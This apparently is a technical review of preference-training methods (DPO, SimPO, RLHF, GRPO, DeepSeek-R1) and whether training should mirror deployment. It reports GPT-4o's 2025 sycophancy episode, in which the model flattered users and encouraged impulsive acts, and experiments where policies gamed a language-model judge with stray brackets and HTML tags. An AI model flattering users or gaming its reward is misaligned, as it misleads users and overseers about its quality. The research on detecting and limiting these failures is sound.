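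SimPO's fixed margin may also be a reasonable substitute for the margin that the reference model supplies for each pair in DPO. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average of these margins in each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range. A fixed margin can't differ between easy and hard pairs, though.

SimPO can overoptimise even on stored data if the learning rate is too high. On the summarisation task, Pythia 1B trained with SimPO overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with every margin tested, and larger margins made this worse. DPO is known to work well at that rate. SimPO did much better at $2\times10^{-7}$. Its success in 2024 is therefore compatible with the online failures, since a low learning rate, stored responses and a suitable margin can together keep the policy close enough to where it started.

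### When users' approval became a training signal

A company that runs a popular assistant can train on user feedback from deployment. Users write the prompts, the deployed model writes the responses, and the users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback matches deployment far better than contractors' judgements do.

OpenAI added such data to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

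OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs-up data probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison that varied only the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift that signal caused.

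The tests before release did not stop the update. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If the ratings favoured flattery in both places, a model trained to earn them would pass the trial because it flattered users.

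A click also records a reaction to one response. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, said in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

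### Correcting one fault can produce another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one flaw from a reward can shift optimisation pressure to a different flaw. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
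|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging takes up tokens, which may be why the penalty discouraged it. All the runs also had a KL penalty, but it did not prevent these changes.

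Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem is general by constructing four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, the correction and every measurement on a fixed set of test responses are identical, even if the test includes the true reward. In one case the correction works cleanly, in another it works but increases a different bias, and in the other two it does harm. A developer therefore cannot determine which case applies from any score on the fixed responses.

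The remedy is to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the resulting policy's responses, including features the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence of this kind to show it worked cleanly. Even this test covers only the features the developer thinks to measure.

This is a good argument for one form of matching, which is testing a reward on the kind of responses the optimised policy will write. It also explains why removing a known bias from the reward is not enough to make hard optimisation safe.

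### Is the measure to blame?

A defender of matching can reply that these are all failures to measure the goal. Thumbs-up clicks and reward model scores are only proxies for user welfare and quality, so a developer who trains on them has not matched the real objective. On this view, the KL penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do but does not improve the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge".

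Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran experiments that test this reply fairly directly. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two rewards. One reward used a fixed rule to check the final answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with the judgement of a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows how many test problems each model solved.

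| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The rows for no penalty and the KL penalty support the defenders. With the rule, the KL penalty was unnecessary for the larger model and harmful to the smaller one. With the judge, training without a penalty nearly destroyed the larger model's accuracy, and the KL penalty prevented this. The policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags. Several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards omit the KL penalty, which fits this pattern.

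The last row is harder for the defenders to explain. The gradient penalty discourages policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in the parameters, on the theory that sharp peaks in the reward are often errors. Nothing at deployment corresponds to this penalty, yet it raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 67.8% with the same faulty judge. A developer who can't improve the measure can therefore still get a much better model by changing the training objective.

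The gradient penalty also helped when the measure was good. On the harder MATH problems, Ackermann and colleagues again used a rule-based reward and divided the test problems into five groups by difficulty. Between the 250th and 1,000th training steps, accuracy fell in four of the groups without a penalty and rose in all five with the gradient penalty. Most of these changes were one or two points, so some could be noise. If the declines are real, bad measurement can't be the whole explanation for the harm from hard optimisation, because the check on the answers was reliable.

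Better measurement also takes a lot of data, because by Aouad and colleagues' formula, the limit on the gain from RLHF rises extremely slowly with more comparisons. New comparisons of the current policy's responses should help more than more comparisons of older responses. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model at each stage, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. This assumes that the formula for reinforcement learning holds at every stage, which they did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both a better reward and a limit on how far the policy moves. Inoculation prompting is another response to rewards that a developer knows are flawed.

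More data can't close the gap between what raters or users choose and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out this gap, because the gold model's judgements are correct by definition. It may be the gap that mattered most for GPT-4o, since the ratings could have recorded exactly what users liked at the time. Lambert and Calandra suggest that objective mismatch in RLHF may exist because human preferences have no formal objective. If so, the defenders are asking developers to match an objective that nobody can write down, and developers still have to decide how hard to optimise the substitute.

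## Whether matching favours simpler training pipelines

RLHF uses a reward model and a reference model to train the policy, but users only get text from the policy. If training should mirror deployment, it can seem to follow that a developer should remove these extra models. Meng and colleagues argue both that SimPO's reward is closer to what guides generation and that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation.

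This inference joins two separate claims. The matching principle concerns the objective, which is what training tries to achieve. Simplicity concerns the means, such as how many models, stages and settings a developer needs to achieve it. A method can have either property without the other:

| | Simple pipeline | Elaborate pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Single-stage reinforcement learning with a rule that checks answers | InfAlign |
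| Mismatched | DPO | Inoculation with a learned token |

InfAlign matches training to the decoding procedure by using extra sampling and a transformed reward, and MIPU also gets a closer match by adding steps to training. DPO has a simple pipeline, but it learns from stored responses and scores them with a reference model. Inoculation with a learned token is deliberately mismatched and needs an extra stage to teach the model the token.

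Moving from RLHF to DPO made training simpler but less matched to deployment. DPO removes the reward model and reinforcement learning, but the policy no longer trains on its own current responses.

### What SimPO removes and adds

One way to measure simplicity is to count the models a developer runs during preference training. Standard RLHF with PPO uses four, including a value network, which predicts how much reward a finished response will get from the part written so far.

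| Method | Models | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Generated during training |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | Stored |
| SimPO | Policy | Stored |
| GRPO with a rule-based checker and no KL penalty | Policy | Generated during training |

In tests on Llama 3 8B with eight GPUs, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO.

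They also note that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if the developer runs the reference model separately, although this is not standard practice. The reference model is frozen and the responses are stored, so its log-probabilities for them never change. A developer can compute them once, save two numbers for each pair, and unload the reference model before training starts. For the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, that is about 122,000 numbers. Later runs on the same data can reuse the results.

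SimPO also adds a margin, $\gamma$, that has to be tuned by hand, which Meng and colleagues list as a limitation. Their best values ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across four setups. A full search over their settings, including four learning rates, would take 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Even if each SimPO run is 20% shorter, the search would take about three times as long. The burden may be smaller in practice, because in the tests on Phi-3 Medium a poorly chosen setting did less harm to SimPO than to DPO.

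### One stage or two

Some methods drop a training stage. ORPO and the related method ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) can start from a pretrained model and do supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage by adding the two losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) split each method into two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by training on only the preference part of the loss. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

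| Training | ORPO: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | ASFT: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage with the combined loss | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Supervised stage, then the combined loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Supervised stage, then the preference loss alone | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

With two stages, ORPO scored about the same as DPO, which got 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.5 on Arena-Hard. Extra data can't explain the improvement, because both versions used only UltraFeedback and had similar training budgets. The middle row shows that a supervised stage did not help when the later loss kept the supervised term.

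Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the supervised term is redundant there, because the preference loss already raises the probability of preferred responses. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ for the weight on the preference loss. ASFT's combined loss then simplifies to

$$-(1+\lambda)\log p_w-\lambda\log(1-p_l)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the best value they found, raising the probability of the preferred response counts twice as much as lowering that of the rejected one. With separate stages, the developer can finish imitation training first and then give the two changes equal weight.

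The one-stage and two-stage versions both end with a policy that runs alone, and neither uses a reference model, so the matching principle gives no reason to prefer one. The added supervised stage can also be small. In a further test with a larger set of conversations for that stage, most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5–10% of the data. Adding DPO's scale parameter $\beta$, which ORPO and ASFT originally lacked, raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores by a further 3.5 and 8.3 points.

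### Why a reward model can help without adding information

The best argument for an elaborate pipeline concerns RLHF's separate reward model. RLHF often gives better results with this extra step than DPO does without it, even though both learn from the same comparisons and, in theory, have the same optimum. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

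In the ideal case, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum of each loss, training a policy through a reward model provably leads to the same policy as training it directly on the comparisons. The reward model can't contain more information about raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and new samples from the policy add none if that same reward model labels them.

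Swamy and colleagues then compared the two routes on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models. The offline route was DPO on human comparisons. For the online route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. Both routes used the same loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the preference data or only a fraction. A round of online training with no new human judgements also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

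Their explanation is that recognising a good response is often easier to learn than writing one. In their maze example, a model can learn what counts as success from a few routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall. To learn a policy directly, it needs examples that show which way to turn in every cell.

Suppose the maze has 100 cells and a known layout, and only the location of the goal is unknown. There are then 100 possible rewards, and a planner can work out the best policy for each. But there are $4^{100}$ possible policies, since a policy assigns one of four directions to every cell. In standard bounds, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is 4.6 for the rewards and 139 for the policies, so learning the policy directly could take about 30 times as many examples as learning the reward.

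On this account, a separate reward model narrows the search for a policy. The developer fits a simple reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well on it. DPO instead uses an implicit reward computed from the policy's token probabilities. To get these right, the model has to learn how promising each next token is given everything that might follow, which is as hard as learning to write.

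The reward model in the experiment was the same size as the policy, so it could in principle represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore also have to assume that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. In their favour, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. Reward models that scored a whole summary at once were also more accurate on held-out comparisons than ones built from token probabilities.

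They tested the explanation on two tasks where checking should be no easier than writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, the policy is about as simple as the reward. The advantage of online training shrank to about 1 percentage point at most.
- **Word overlap with a reference summary.** A checker for this score, called ROUGE-L, needs to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it out. Online training gave no improvement.

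Exposure bias could also explain the two-word result, since a two-word summary leaves almost no room for a model to go wrong in its own text. The overlap result is better evidence, because only the score changed and the summaries were still long enough for errors to build up. If training on its own outputs were enough to help the model, it should have helped there too.

All of this evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to falsify their hypothesis. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, but they saw no sign of it closing at the sizes they could test.

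Raheja and Pochhi describe a rival explanation based on coverage. Offline methods such as DPO need stored responses that cover whatever any policy might write, whereas online methods need coverage only of what the best policy would write. For example, if the stored pairs contain no responses with invented quotations, DPO has no direct signal against them, but an online policy that starts inventing them can get a low reward immediately. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, but point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not fully close the gap with online methods.

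Under either explanation, the extra components help the policy get closer to an optimum that DPO shares. A developer can therefore fully accept the matching principle and still have good reason to train a reward model that won't be deployed.

### Dropping the value network

Developers have also simplified reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to deployment. PPO's value network is often as large as the policy, as *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) notes, so it takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of PPO that needs less memory.

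GRPO scores each response against its group's average, so it doesn't need the value network's prediction. The advantage of response $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The price is that the developer has to generate several responses to every prompt, and a group in which all or none are correct gives no signal.

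*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason for dropping the value network. Its prediction is very hard to get right when only the final answer earns a reward, because a long solution may, for example, start with a mistake and correct it later. Dropping the value network also fits the matching principle, since users never see it, but that was not why it was dropped. GRPO still trains the policy to earn more reward on its own responses, as PPO does.

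### What DeepSeek abandoned and what it added

The company DeepSeek used GRPO to train two reasoning models. For the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The reward came from rules that checked the final answer and the format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning them:

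1. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek also gave up on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this value model was hard to train, so the policy could not keep improving through search.

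None of these reasons depends on what the deployed model does. Guo and colleagues say that tree search and majority voting could complement the finished model at deployment, where voting raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. They also caution that their failures don't prove the abandoned methods can't work. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a recipe that does use process-level rewards, in a first stage meant to shape the model's reasoning. The second stage rewards only final answers.

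R1-Zero's simple pipeline had costs. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company used four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
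3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's best responses with material on other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts, with rules for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
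| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages barely changed the AIME score and lowered two other scores, but they greatly improved chat and instruction following. Guo and colleagues call both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "indispensable" to the full pipeline. They used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

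DeepSeek's language reward is a small example of matching making a pipeline more complicated. The extra reward brought training closer to what users want. It made the output easier to read but slightly lowered benchmark performance.

### A single stage for small models

After DeepSeek-R1, researchers working with smaller models added many techniques to reinforcement learning, such as changing the length limit in stages or filtering problems by difficulty. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested in *JustRL* whether these techniques were necessary. They trained two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO in one stage, with fixed settings, a simple rule-based checker and no KL penalty. They added only a common adjustment to GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability.

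| Starting model | JustRL | More elaborate method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2, nine stages) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA, partial solutions as hints) |

The scores are average accuracies over nine mathematics benchmarks. The leads are small, so they are better evidence that the extra techniques were unnecessary than that they were harmful. He and colleagues estimate that JustRL used about half as much computation as the rival methods. This estimate assumes the rivals discarded half of the samples they generated, but without that assumption JustRL would still have used a similar amount of computation or less. They also report that adding a length penalty or a more forgiving checker could make results worse by reducing the model's exploration.

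JustRL's training is simple, but it doesn't match the test conditions especially closely. JustRL sampled at temperature 1.0 in training and 0.7 in testing, and allowed about twice as many tokens in testing. Its single training stage also came at the end of a longer process, because both starting models had already learned from larger models' solutions. The experiments covered only mathematics.

### When matching is a reason to simplify

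Matching supports removing a part of the pipeline if that part changes the training objective. DPO's reference model changes it, because the model's probabilities appear in the formula for the best policy. A value network only helps training reach the best policy, so whether to keep it depends on its accuracy and the resources it uses.

A part of the pipeline that changes the training objective may still protect the policy from a bad reward, so the case for removing it is strongest when the reward is reliable, as with JustRL's mathematics checker. Another option is to keep the part but limit its effect. R1-Zero's training kept a weak KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes without permanently keeping it close to its starting point.

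The model also has to be capable enough to learn from the matched objective alone. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on pretrained models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it reached 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning was a worse match, because the prefixes came from another model, but it was simpler for anyone who already had those responses. Producing them had required the four-stage pipeline.

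Finally, matching simplifies the training pipeline only if the deployed task is narrow enough for one objective to cover it. A model that only solves mathematics problems may need just a checker and one stage of reinforcement learning. If the model must also write well, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, matching its training more closely to its use will probably require more rewards and stages.
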